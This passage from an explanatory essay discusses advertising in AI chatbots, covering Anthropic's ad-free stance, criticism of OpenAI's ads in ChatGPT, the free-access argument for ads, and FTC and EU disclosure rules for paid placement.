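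Anthropic has decided against ads and made this a selling point. University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt response* (2026) describes its Super Bowl commercial, in which a chatbot trainer interrupts fitness advice to promote shoe inserts, followed by the words "Ads are coming to A.I. But not to Claude". The decision removes one source of trade-off loss from Claude's own app, but it doesn't remove proxy loss. It also doesn't bind other businesses that build on Claude, as the sponsored flight tests showed.

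### The case against ads and the case for free access

Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that selling ads gives OpenAI a growing incentive to use what people have confided in ChatGPT, though Hitzig doesn't consider advertising immoral in itself. Hitzig says people told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, which created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". Hitzig compares OpenAI's promises with Facebook's. Facebook once told users that they would control their data and vote on policy changes, and later went back on this.

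*First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026), written on the second day of the pilot, similarly compares OpenAI's first ads to Google's and Facebook's, which also looked harmless at first. It notes that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new ad formats and ways of buying ads. *Advertising Will Change AI* (dfewer) argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer with more money than the user, so the developer starts to optimise its users for its advertisers.

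OpenAI's record since then partly supports these critics. In February it said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. In July SE Ranking found ads under 28.69% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, though the prompts were commercial questions, many of which may not have counted as sensitive. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March. But OpenAI still promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and no audit has caught it breaking that promise.

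The argument for ads is that most people don't pay. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026 and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about 6%, according to figures cited by Xu and colleagues. On OpenAI's podcast, Awan presented ads as a way to decide who gets to use the best AI, according to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing in 2025. Ad sales of $3 billion a year would cover up to a third of that, although its costs have presumably risen since.

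Users seem willing to accept ads in return for free access. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most of its consumer panel would do so, but that they dislike ads that make it hard to tell information from promotion. Stuff's *Ads are coming to AI* (2026) likewise defends ads as long as they are transparent.

The argument for free access therefore supports labelled ads beside the answer. Nobody in this debate defends letting payment change the answer itself. Hitzig objects that labelled ads may lead to paid changes in the answers, and a company could address much of this objection by letting outsiders inspect how it trains and selects its models.

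### What disclosure law requires

The main US rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2013, FTC staff told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from organic ones. In a 2015 policy statement, the FTC explained that an ad is deceptive if its format misleads people into thinking it isn't an ad. In 2023, FTC staff wrote that people should know when an AI product's answer steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

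Including a sponsored flight in an answer without labeling it would therefore be legally risky for the booking site. But staff guidance doesn't bind the courts, and the FTC would have to prove deception in each case.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans showing search results without clearly disclosing any paid ads or any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. Such payments include a larger commission offered in return for a better position, but not a standard fee that doesn't affect the ranking. The directive also requires businesses that let consumers search offers from different sellers to explain the main factors that determine the order of the offers.

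The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to mark each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and explain the main reasons why the user is seeing it. It bars them from targeting ads by profiling people on sensitive data, such as health or religion, which addresses part of Hitzig's concern. It is less clear whether these rules cover chatbots, because the act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't obviously fit that definition.

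Both legal systems tie disclosure mainly to an identifiable ad or payment. ChatGPT's labelled ads fit these rules fairly easily. If a company releases the model version that keeps people chatting longest, or leaves a rating error uncorrected because it favours advertisers, no seller has paid for a particular recommendation, so there is nothing to label.
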